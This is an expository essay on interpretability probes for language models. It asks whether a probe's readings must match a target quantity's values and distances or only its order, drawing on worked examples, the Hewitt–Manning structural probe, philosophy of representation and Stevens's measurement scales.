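# Whether interpretability probes must resemble the quantities they measure or need only preserve their order

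## What a probe reads and what it could be asked to preserve

A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict some property from the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. The property might be the sentiment of a restaurant review, the birth year of a person named in the text, or whether the network is about to get a sum wrong. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Researchers mostly use probes to find out what information a network holds and at which stage of its computation, and some safety researchers also use them to detect unwanted behaviour.

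In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached simple classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers measuring the temperature in many places at once. A thermometer is useful because we know how its reading relates to the temperature. It is much less settled how a probe's reading relates to its target, or what that relation needs to be.

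### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Each of them adds its output to what is already there. A survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum,

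$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting list and the other terms are the outputs of the modules. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, and most of the probes discussed here read activations of this kind.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) studies Llama 2 models in which an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. An activation is therefore a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much weight to give each number when adding them up.

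Alain and Bengio found that probes do better on later layers, even though these cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so it can only change the format of the information or lose some of it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block they measured, because the later layers held the information in a format the probes could use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare this to a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains the whole picture but which nobody could read in time to escape. A probe's success establishes what is usually called decodability, which is how well one can predict a property from activations on data that the probe has not seen. For a linear probe, it is how well one can do so with very simple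 arithmetic.

### Building a linear probe

The researcher collects inputs with known labels, runs them through the model and stores the activation of each at a chosen layer and position. A linear probe then turns an activation $h$ into a single number, the probe score:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction, $b$ is a constant, and $w \cdot h$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Some studies, such as *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), first put every entry of the activation on a common scale. Probes differ in how $w$ and $b$ are found.

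Take an invented model whose activations have only two numbers, and four restaurant reviews, two positive and two negative, each with a star rating.

| Review | Activation | Stars | Difference-of-means score | Regression prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | (3, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3.3 |
| B, positive | (5, 3) | 5 | 9 | 5.3 |
| C, negative | (1, 2) | 2 | −4 | 1.8 |
| D, negative | (1, 0) | 1 | −6 | 1.5 |

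The simplest way to choose the direction is to subtract the mean of the negative activations from the mean of the positive ones. The positive activations average (4, 2) and the negative ones (1, 1), so the direction is $w = (3, 1)$. Setting $b = -9$ puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. Review A then scores $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 - 9 = 1$, and review D scores $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 - 9 = -6$. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this method, under the name mass-mean probing, to the study of how models represent true and false statements.

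Logistic regression instead fits the probability of the labels. It turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, so that a score of 0 means 50 per cent and a score of 2 means 88 per cent, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the true labels as probable as possible. When a line separates the classes perfectly, as here, larger weights always improve the fit, so researchers add a penalty on large weights. The size of the scores then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. With a very weak penalty, the direction in this example approaches (1, 0), which ignores the second number. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes the same distinction between probes that exploit the geometry of the classes and those that only maximise the probability of the labels.

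Where the label is itself a number, the researcher can fit the score to it directly by least squares. Gurnee and Tegmark did this for dates and map coordinates with ridge regression, which minimises

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2,$$

where $A$ holds the activations, $Y$ the true values and $W$ the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. With no penalty, and a constant added, the four star ratings above give $\hat{y} = (5h_1 + h_2 + 4)/6$. The direction is again a different one, and the score now comes in stars.

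### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of inputs whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold. It does not depend on how far the scores are from the threshold.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses a probe to detect mistaken uses of software tools, the AUROC is the probability that a wrong call scores higher than a correct one. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. The difference-of-means probe above has an AUROC of 1, because A and B both outscore C and D. Cubing the scores changes 1, 9, −4 and −6 to 1, 729, −64 and −216 but leaves the AUROC at 1. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026)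 notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the whole curve unchanged.

Spearman rank correlation does for numeric labels what AUROC does for classes. It replaces the scores and the labels by their ranks and correlates the ranks. $R^2$, the coefficient of determination, compares the values themselves:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

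where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe gets 1, a probe that always returns the average gets 0, and a worse one goes negative.

The four reviews show how far these can part. Against the star ratings, both columns of scores in the table have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1. The regression predictions have an $R^2$ of 0.92. The difference-of-means scores, taken as if they were stars, have an $R^2$ of −10. Most of that failure is a matter of units, since the best linear rescaling brings it up to 0.91. Rescale the cubed scores in the same way and $R^2$ stops at 0.72, although the order is still perfect. (These figures come from the same four points that fixed the probes; a real study would use fresh data.)

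Gurnee and Tegmark found a gap of this kind in Llama 2. When they reduced the activations to a few main dimensions and gradually added more, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than $R^2$, so the order of places and dates could be recovered from considerably fewer dimensions than their values. For probabilities, the counterpart to $R^2$ is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) distorted predicted probabilities without changing their order. Such a change does not affect measures based on order, but the Brier score was best when the probabilities were close to their undistorted values.

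These figures mean little without something to compare them with. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that gets 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Gurnee and Tegmark reported an $R^2$ of 0.219 for places in New York City with the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.359 with the largest. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that scores at this level cannot distinguish a map of the city from clues in the spelling of the names.

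### Steering and erasure

A probe can score well on any of these measures even if the model's own computation doesn't depend on the information the probe detects, so researchers also intervene on the activations to check whether it does.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and observing the output. Adding the direction (3, 1) once to review D's activation moves it from (1, 0) to (4, 1) and raises its score from −6 to 4. The score would rise by the same arithmetic in any model, so the informative test is whether the text the model goes on to write changes too. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, moved activations along a "birth year" direction in Llama 2, and the model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year changed from the correct 1902 to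 1929, 1957 and 1968.

Erasure goes the other way and deletes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Erasing the probe's direction moves review B's activation from (5, 3) to (−0.4, 1.2) and gives every review the same score of −9, so the old probe can no longer tell them apart. In a space of thousands of dimensions, though, a newly trained probe may well find the same property along another direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) criticizes experiments that erase only one direction for this reason. Iterative nullspace projection repeatedly trains a new probe and erases its direction until no linear probe does better than chance.

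### Three kinds of target quantity

So far "the property" has meant several different things. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) usefully distinguish the world, the data produced by someone's observation of the world, and the network's internal state. They treat a probe as a simple map from the internal state to a simplified picture of the world. In one of their examples, a network trained on Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked sentiment. On their account, the target there is the reviewer's state of mind, and human labellers supply its value independently of the network.

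The most familiar kind of target quantity is a fact about the world. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the actual death years of historical figures and coordinates of cities, regardless of what Llama 2 would have answered.

The target can also be the value that the model will output. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 for each person's birth year and trained their probe to predict its answer. This makes no difference for Popper, whose birth year the model gets right. If the model gets someone's birth year wrong, the label is that wrong year, and a perfect probe would return it.

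The target may instead be a state that researchers posit in the model itself, such as its confidence in an answer or an emotion concept active while it writes. The probe's arithmetic can stay the same. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines two methods from separate lines of research side by side: ridge regression for place and time, and projection onto a difference-of-means direction for pain and emotion. But researchers have no reference record of how confident a model was on a given occasion.

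Probes for a model's answer and probes for the correct answer can be distinguished only on questions the model gets wrong, because otherwise the two answers are the same. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the small model Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. If the sum is 327 + 471 and the model is about to write 698, the correct first digit is 7 and the model's is 6. Sun and colleagues trained some probes on the correct digit and others on the digit the model would produce, using 800 sums of which the model got about half wrong. In the later layers, both kinds of probe were more than 90 per cent accurate. A probe that merely returned the model's own digit could have matched the correct one only about half the time, so the two kinds were picking up different information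 from the same activations.

It is less clear how the correct digit came to be in the activations. At layer 5, the numbers to be added were already easy to decode, but the probes could not yet recover the answer. This is evidence that the probes had not learnt to add. Sun and colleagues suggest only that the activations hold partial and noisy information about the result, which the probe refines and the model may fail to convert into its answer.

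They also built detectors to predict when the model was about to make an error. Some simply compared the readings of two probes and flagged a disagreement. Most of the detectors were right more than 90 per cent of the time. The labels recorded only whether the digit was correct, not how confident the model was. A model can be confident and wrong, so detecting errors is different from measuring confidence.

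### Likeness, order or distance

In the same experiment, a plain regression probe, which has to place all the digits on a single line, did badly at every layer. Logistic regression with a separate direction for each digit succeeded, and so did a probe that read the digit as an angle around a circle. The information was therefore present, but it was not arranged in order along a single direction, as the regression probe requires.

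A probe's readings might have to resemble the quantity it measures, or they might only have to match its order, or its distances as well. Consider a probe for birth years and three people born in 1900, 1910 and 1950. Readings of 1, 2 and 3 put them in the right order but misstate the distances, since the second gap should be four times the first. Readings of 1, 2 and 6 also get the distances right, up to a choice of unit. Measurement theory calls the first scale ordinal and the second interval. Neither set of readings looks much like a year, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a projection of an activation to resemble one. We can at least compare birth-year readings with the actual dates, but we have nothing similar to check a probe for confidence or an emotion concept against.

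## What it means for a reading to resemble a quantity

A paint chip resembles a wall when both are the same green. Philosophers call this first-order resemblance, meaning that two things share the property at issue. A probe score can almost never resemble its target in this way. A probe might estimate the year someone was born or whether they enjoyed a meal, but its score is a number, and neither the score nor the activation behind it has those properties. A thermometer reading doesn't resemble temperature in this way either, since the height of the mercury is a length.

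In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a weaker requirement, which they called second-order isomorphism. The relations among the representations must match the relations among the objects, whatever the representations themselves are like. Your mental representation of a square need not be square, for example, but it should be closer to your representation of a rectangle than to your representation of a flash of green light. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement to language models.

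Cowley and colleagues looked for a match of this kind between two sets of concepts inside Gemma 2 2B: 18 words for water in its various states, such as "slush" and "steam", and temperatures in degrees. For each concept they built a difference-of-means vector from texts that express it and texts that do not. Then they computed what they call moves, which are differences between two vectors in the same set, for instance from icy water to boiling water or from 1 to 100 °C. If two moves are alike among the water words, are the corresponding moves alike among the numbers? They compared only the ranks of these similarities, and at layer 10 the Spearman correlation was 0.62. With the labels shuffled it averaged 0.31. (It stays above zero because two moves that share an endpoint are similar under any labelling.)

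The moves themselves pointed in quite different directions. The cosine between a water move and its numerical counterpart averaged 0.07, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. A linear probe trained to read temperature from the numbers would therefore probably do badly on the water words, even though the two sets are arranged in partly the same way.

Philosophers of mind have a more general term for such matches. A structural correspondence, in the definition used by Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is a relation-preserving map. We assign each internal state $a$ to something in the world, $f(a)$, in such a way that for some relation $R$ among the states and some relation $S$ among the things,

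$$a \mathrel{R} b \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(a) \mathrel{S} f(b).$$

$R$ and $S$ can be relations of entirely different kinds. Williams's example is the place cells of the rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat is at a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite each other, so the pattern of excitation among the cells follows the pattern of nearness among the spots.

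### Order is already a structure

Suppose a birth-year probe always gives the later-born person the higher score. Then "is greater than" among the scores matches "was born later than" among the people, which is all the definition above requires. Preserving order is therefore a structural correspondence, though a weak one, because it preserves only one relation. Since probes that preserve order also resemble their targets, the remaining question is how much structure a probe must preserve.

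The three people born in 1900, 1910 and 1950 can illustrate the steps.

| What the readings preserve | Example readings | What a researcher may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 1, 2, 3 | who was born later |
| Order, and which gaps are larger | 1, 2, 4 | also that the second gap exceeds the first |
| Gaps, up to a choice of unit | 1, 2, 6 | also that the second gap is four times the first |

The readings in the middle row, 1, 2 and 4, get the size of the second gap wrong but rank the gaps correctly. This is a weak constraint with three people, but the number of gaps grows much faster than the number of people, so fewer and fewer sets of readings put all the gaps in the right order as we add people. Cowley and colleagues also compared ranks, but they ranked the distances between moves, which gives much more information about the moves' arrangement than ranking the moves themselves would.

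Philosophers who write about analogue representation, in which the amount of one quantity stands for the amount of another, disagree about how closely the two must correspond. Corey Maley, in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete* (2011), requires a linear relation, in which equal increases in the number represented go with equal increases in the physical quantity that represents it. Jacob Beck, whose *Perception Is Analog* (2019) argues from the way people discriminate magnitudes, requires only that one quantity rise with the other. This allows a compressed scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 100 to 200. In *The Structure of Analog Representation* (2023), Lee, Myers and Rabin look instead for rules that map structural features of the representing states to structural features of what they represent. Linearity is one of many such rules, and they treat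 being analogue as a matter of degree.

The readings 1, 2 and 3 are not an analogue representation of the three birth years on Maley's account, but they can be on Beck's. A researcher may draw the same conclusions from them on either account.

### Parse trees in the activations

The best-known attempt to find more than order in a language model's activations is the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published in 2019. Hewitt (2024) reprints the study and looks back on it in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*. The probe targeted grammar, which linguists represent by drawing a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", the verb "moves" is one link from its subject "cat", although four words stand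 between them, and three links from "fox", which is much closer in the sentence. If a model encoded these distances, they could be used to identify "cat" as the word the verb has to agree with.

Distances between pairs of words call for a different kind of probe from the ones described so far. Hewitt and Manning multiplied each activation by a matrix $B$, the same for every sentence, and measured the squared straight-line distance between the results:

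$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2.$$

They then adjusted $B$ to make these squared distances as close as possible to the distances $d_T$ in the trees that linguists had drawn, by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{sentences}} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the sentence. The matrix picks out the part of the activation space that best fits the trees, on the assumption that a model needs the rest of the space for other things.

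Hewitt and Manning at first used the square because it worked better. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) found a reason for it in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Take a word $R$ with three dependants, $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. Each dependant is one link from $R$ and two links from the others. For unsquared distances in space to match these, $C_1$ and $C_2$ must be 2 apart while each is 1 away from $R$, which is possible only if $R$ lies halfway along the straight line between them. The same goes for $C_1$ and $C_3$. But then $C_2$ and $C_3$ are both at the point directly opposite $C_1$, when they ought to be 2 apart. Every tree that branches contains this pattern, so only an unbranched chain can keep its unsquared distances, however many dimensions the space has.

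Squared distances avoid the difficulty. If $R$ is at (0, 0, 0) and its dependants are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distance from $R$ to each dependant is 1, and between any two dependants it is 1 + 1 = 2, as in the tree. This works for every tree if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A path of $m$ links is then $m$ perpendicular steps of length 1, so the squared distance between its ends is $m$ by Pythagoras's theorem. Coenen and colleagues add that random directions in a space of very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a network could build an approximate version by placing each word a random step away from the word it depends on.

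This explains why squared distances can fit a tree, but not why they should fit these activations better than every alternative. Hewitt points out that the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences along each axis, can also reproduce a tree exactly. It did worse in practice, and he leaves the reason open.

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, on newspaper sentences not used to train the probe. They joined the words of each sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counted how many of its links were correct.

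| What the distances come from | Correct links | Spearman correlation with tree distances |
|---|---|---|
| Each word simply linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The comparisons show that the probe had not simply learnt to parse. It had the same freedom to choose $B$ in every row of the table but the first, and on vectors without context it did worse than a rule that ignores grammar. A matrix that reduced the 1,024 numbers of an activation to 64 or 128 did about as well as a full one. In a companion test, the squared length of a transformed activation followed the word's depth in the tree, and with BERT-large it identified the topmost word in about 90 per cent of sentences.

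They trained the probe on the distances themselves, but both columns of the table depend only on order. Hewitt notes that taking the square root of every predicted distance would change the values but none of the published scores. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that a tree and its distances determine each other, and that even the ranking of the distances between all pairs of words is enough to reconstruct the tree, because the correct links are the shortest distances. Someone who only wants to know which word depends on which therefore needs only the ranking.

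The values are much less accurate. Two directly linked words should have a squared distance of 1, but when Coenen and colleagues averaged this distance over many sentences for each type of grammatical link, they got figures from about 1.2, for example between a verb and its particle, to about 2.5, between a passive verb and its auxiliary. Read literally, the larger figure would put a passive verb two or three links away from its auxiliary. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation has a quantitative side that ordinary grammar lacks. They may be right, but we would also expect systematic departures from 1 if something other than grammar affected the distances.

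Later work at least partly supports the second possibility. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT, and tested them on purpose-built sentences. The probes tended to link words just because they were close together. Separating a subject from its verb with a few adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a depth of ten links, the probes did no better than the raw activations without any matrix. The probes still beat the comparison methods overall, and the predictability of the words made little difference.

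That last result seems to conflict with a finding by Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), which Diego-Simón and colleagues cite, that probe performance does not carry over to Jabberwocky sentences, which keep real grammar but use invented words. Both results may well be right, however, because a surprising word, unlike an invented one, has still appeared in the model's training data.

Other researchers changed the probe's geometry. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) observes that squared distances can record whether two words are linked but not also the type and direction of the link, and it introduces a probe that adds angles to record these. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) fitted the trees in a curved space and found that words were more clearly arranged by depth there than in a flat space. The activations are the same in each case, but the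 researcher chooses which relation among them to compare with the tree. With enough relations to choose from, one is likely to fit.

### Why a correspondence is not enough

Two old philosophical objections bear on what such a fit can establish. Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), argued that resemblance cannot be what makes a picture represent something. If a portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles him, he resembles the portrait just as much, yet he doesn't represent it. Everything also resembles itself perfectly, but very few things represent themselves.

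Defenders of structural accounts accept this but deny that they ever meant resemblance to be enough on its own. Williams reports that hardly any of them think correspondence is sufficient for representation. They add a condition about use, which runs in one direction. For example, a rat uses its place cells to find its way around a maze, and not the reverse.

The other objection is more damaging to probing. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Applied to internal states, it runs as follows:

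1. Take any collection of internal states and any collection of things in the world that has as many members. We can pair them off one to one.
2. A relation, for the purpose of comparing structures, is nothing more than the list of pairs that stand in it.
3. So we may call two states "related" whenever the things paired with them are related. The states then mirror the things perfectly.
4. Every collection of states therefore corresponds to every structure of the same size.
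5. If correspondence were enough for representation, every collection of states would represent all of those structures at once, which is absurd.

We should reject the second step because distance between activations is a relation we can measure, not one made up by copying a list of pairs from the world. Li and colleagues take this approach in their definition of a world model. They note that if any function could map the activations to the model, one could run any function and call its output the world. They therefore admit only functions from a class that the researcher has fixed in advance as simple, such as linear ones.

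Linearity alone doesn't solve the problem. A linear probe on the smallest Llama 2 has 4,096 weights and a constant. Unless the activations are affinely dependent, it can fit the birth years of 4,097 people exactly, even if we shuffle the years. To learn anything from the probe, we have to test it on people it was not fitted to. An arbitrary pairing wouldn't help predict a new person's birth year, so success on new data rules out the kind of correspondence that Newman showed how to construct.

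Resemblance alone does not determine which of several real structures the activations correspond to, since structures in the world often resemble one another. The usual reply to Newman, which Nicholas Shea develops in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is that the system must exploit the correspondence. In Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's (2017) causal version, the system's success has to depend on how close the correspondence is. For example, if the connections among a rat's place cells matched the maze less well, the rat should find worse routes.

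Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, in a pattern that happened to match something outside the brain, but this would fail the first condition because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

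### Colour words and the text behind them

The second condition poses a difficulty for language models, because many of them process only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the statistics of the signals so well that it can stand in for one of the islanders. It can reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and, in their view, cannot represent one. Søgaard (2023) and others have answered that structural correspondences supply the missing link to the world.

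Colour is the standard test case. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave BERT and two similar models prompts containing colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the activations with CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which colours that look alike lie close together. Although the models had learnt only from text, the pattern of similarities among their activations followed that among the colours to a modest but statistically significant degree. This is second-order resemblance in Shepard and Chipman's sense, with CIELAB as the outside standard.

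Williams doubts that it shows that the models represent colours. People write about turquoise and navy in patterns that themselves reflect how the colours look. The models may be exploiting a correspondence with those patterns of word use, which would make the match with colour a side effect. There is good evidence that text statistics alone can produce this sort of structure. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of things like the relation between countries and capitals. Nava and Wyart (2026) studied word2vec, an early method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it. Words close together in a taxonomy, such as two kinds of animal, occur together more often. From this they proved, under mild conditions, that the main axes of the vectors separate the broad branches of the taxonomy first and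 the finer ones afterwards, and they confirmed the pattern in actual word2vec vectors.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) acknowledge in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that structure also leaves open what the states refer to, although they think language models do represent the world. They describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 small grids of 0s with a single 1, along with a few examples that named the direction of the 1. From examples of north and east alone, GPT-3 could name south and west, even when the experimenters had rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their ordinary directions. The relations among the four words are the same in both versions, so only the examples determined which word went with which side.

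Williams argues that to decide which correspondence a model exploits, we first have to know what counts as success for it, which depends on how developers trained it. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Training on next-word prediction rewards the likely continuation, whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings can penalise an answer because it is false. On this view, a model trained only on prediction succeeds when its output is probable, whereas one later trained on ratings can also have the task of getting the facts right. Knowing the task doesn't by itself settle which correspondence the model exploits, because a model might use a map of the actual world to predict text.

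Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two possibilities. It would adjust the activations to match the real-world structure more closely, then adjust them to match the statistics of the text more closely, and compare how much each change improves the output. Chen and colleagues (2023) did roughly half of this. They moved activations for city names away from the positions that matched the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the right country. As Williams objects, they did not try the same with any structure in the text, and they scored the models on geographical truth although the models had learnt only to predict words.

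The experiment also needs cases where the two structures differ. Capitals offer some, since "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Colours may offer fewer, because how people write about colours depends heavily on how the colours look.

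## What follows when only order is preserved

A researcher who wants to know which of two reviews is more positive does not need a probe that gets the distances between them right. Write $q(x)$ for the amount of the target quantity that belongs to an input $x$, and $s(x)$ for its probe score. The probe preserves order when, for every pair of inputs,

$$q(x) < q(y) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s(x) < s(y).$$

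When a probe preserves only order, equal amounts get equal scores, so the score is a function of the quantity, $s = \varphi(q)$. This function is strictly increasing: a larger amount always gives a larger score. (Heinzerling and Inui use "monotonic" in a related sense, for directions along which moving an activation raises the value the model expresses.) We know nothing else about $\varphi$. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives the example of a strictly increasing function that takes 1, 3, 5 and 7 to −5, 5, 289 and 993 and has no simple formula.

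Some functions, such as squaring, preserve the order of positive numbers but not of negative ones. This matters for probes because their scores are often negative. The four restaurant reviews A, B, C and D had difference-of-means scores of 1, 9, −4 and −6. Squaring gives 1, 81, 16 and 36, which puts both negative reviews above the positive review A. Cubing the scores, as we did earlier, preserves their order.

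### Scales and the claims they allow

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone can measure sensations. After seven years of debate, its members still disagreed about as much as they had at the start. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale had been their test case, thought they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes four kinds of scale by how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

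| Scale | Allowed transformations | Example | What the numbers tell us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers of football players | which things are the same |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | also which is greater |
| Interval | $ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | temperature in Celsius, calendar dates | also how differences compare |
| Ratio | $ax$, with $a > 0$ | length, weight | also how many times greater |

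The reasoning behind the table is easiest to see with lengths. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) points out, so a conclusion about lengths shouldn't depend on which we use.

Later work turned this into a mathematical theory, the representational theory of measurement, whose standard treatment is *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. It treats measurement as a structural correspondence that maps relations among things to relations among numbers. Transformations that turn one such map into another that works equally well are called admissible. Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under all admissible transformations. For example, 110 °F is 1.10 times 100 °F, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8 degrees, and the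 ratio is 1.15. "Ten per cent hotter" is therefore not a meaningful statement about temperature on an interval scale. The ratio between two temperature differences, however, is the same in both units.

If a probe's score is $s = \varphi(q)$, where $q$ is the target quantity and $\varphi$ is strictly increasing, then $\varphi$ can be inverted, so $q$ is also a strictly increasing function of $s$, but we don't know which one. A conclusion drawn from the scores is therefore certain to hold for the target only if it holds under every strictly increasing transformation of the scores.

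We can't tell from the numbers alone what kind of scale they are on. Suppes and Zinnes insist that we also have to know which relations among the measured things the numbers represent. A probe may return its score to six decimal places, but if all we know is that it preserves order, the score is ordinal with respect to its target. The score is also an exact fact about the activation, and the difference between two scores is, up to a constant factor, a real distance in activation space. The restriction to order applies only when we use the scores to make claims about a target such as sentiment or birth year.

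Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to a probe's scores $s(x)$ preserves their ranking by definition. A threshold $t$ still selects the same inputs if we replace it with $g(t)$, because $s(x) > t$ exactly when $g(s(x)) > g(t)$. AUROC and Spearman correlation also stay the same, since both depend only on the order of the scores.

Stevens listed rank correlation among the statistics for interval scales rather than ordinal ones, because he thought it assumes equal intervals between successive ranks. His concern is reasonable as a point about interpretation, since swapping two neighbouring ranks changes the coefficient only slightly, even if the two items are far apart in the target quantity. But Spearman correlation meets his own test for an ordinal statistic, because it stays the same under any order-preserving transformation.

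Means, differences, Pearson correlation and $R^2$ can all change when only order is preserved. For people born in 1900, 1910 and 1950, probe readings of 1, 2 and 6 have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the birth years, and readings of 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.94. Both sets of readings have a Spearman correlation of 1.

### Averages that change places

The failure of means matters most in practice, because so many experiments compare the average probe scores of two groups of inputs. Suppose the two inputs in one group score 1 and 9, and the two in another score 4 and 5. The means are 5 and 4.5, so the first group seems to have more of the target quantity. Taking square roots preserves the order of positive numbers, but the first group becomes 1 and 3, with a mean of 2, and the second becomes 2 and 2.24, with a higher mean of 2.12. If the probe only preserves order, we have no reason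 to trust one of these comparisons more than the other. The AUROC between the groups is 0.5 in both cases, since each group has the higher score in two of the four pairings.

Researchers using the same logistic probe can reach opposite conclusions about which group it rated higher, depending on whether they average its scores or the probabilities computed from them. Researchers do both, and converting scores to probabilities preserves their order. Suppose one group scores 0 and 6 and the other scores 2 and 2. The first group has the higher average score, 3 against 2. Its probabilities are 0.50 and 0.998, which average 0.75, while both probabilities in the second group are 0.88, so the second group has the higher average probability.

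Comparisons of differences are even more fragile. Suppose adding an exclamation mark raises a café review's score from 1 to 2 and a restaurant review's score from 4 to 8. The exclamation mark then appears to have four times the effect on the restaurant review. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other. Taking base-2 logarithms changes the scores to 0 and 1 for the café and 2 and 3 for the restaurant, so the effects are equal and the interaction disappears. The transformation $-1/x$, which is also increasing for positive scores, reverses the interaction, since the café review now rises by 0.5 and the restaurant review by only 0.125.

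In 1978, Geoffrey Loftus drew attention to this problem in memory experiments. Such interactions are called removable, but not all interactions are. If the café review had gone from 1 to 8 and the restaurant review from 2 to 4, the first rise would include the whole of the second, so no increasing transformation could make the first smaller than the second.

There is a condition under which a comparison of means is safe as well. One group of scores lies above another throughout if, for every threshold $t$,

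$$P(s_A > t) \ge P(s_B > t),$$

with a strict inequality for at least one threshold. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. For two groups of the same size, we can check it by listing each group from lowest to highest and comparing the lists position by position. If every score in A's list is at least as high as its counterpart in B's, an increasing transformation leaves it so, and the transformed scores of A still have the higher average. In the example above, 1 is below 4 but 9 is above 5, so neither group dominates.

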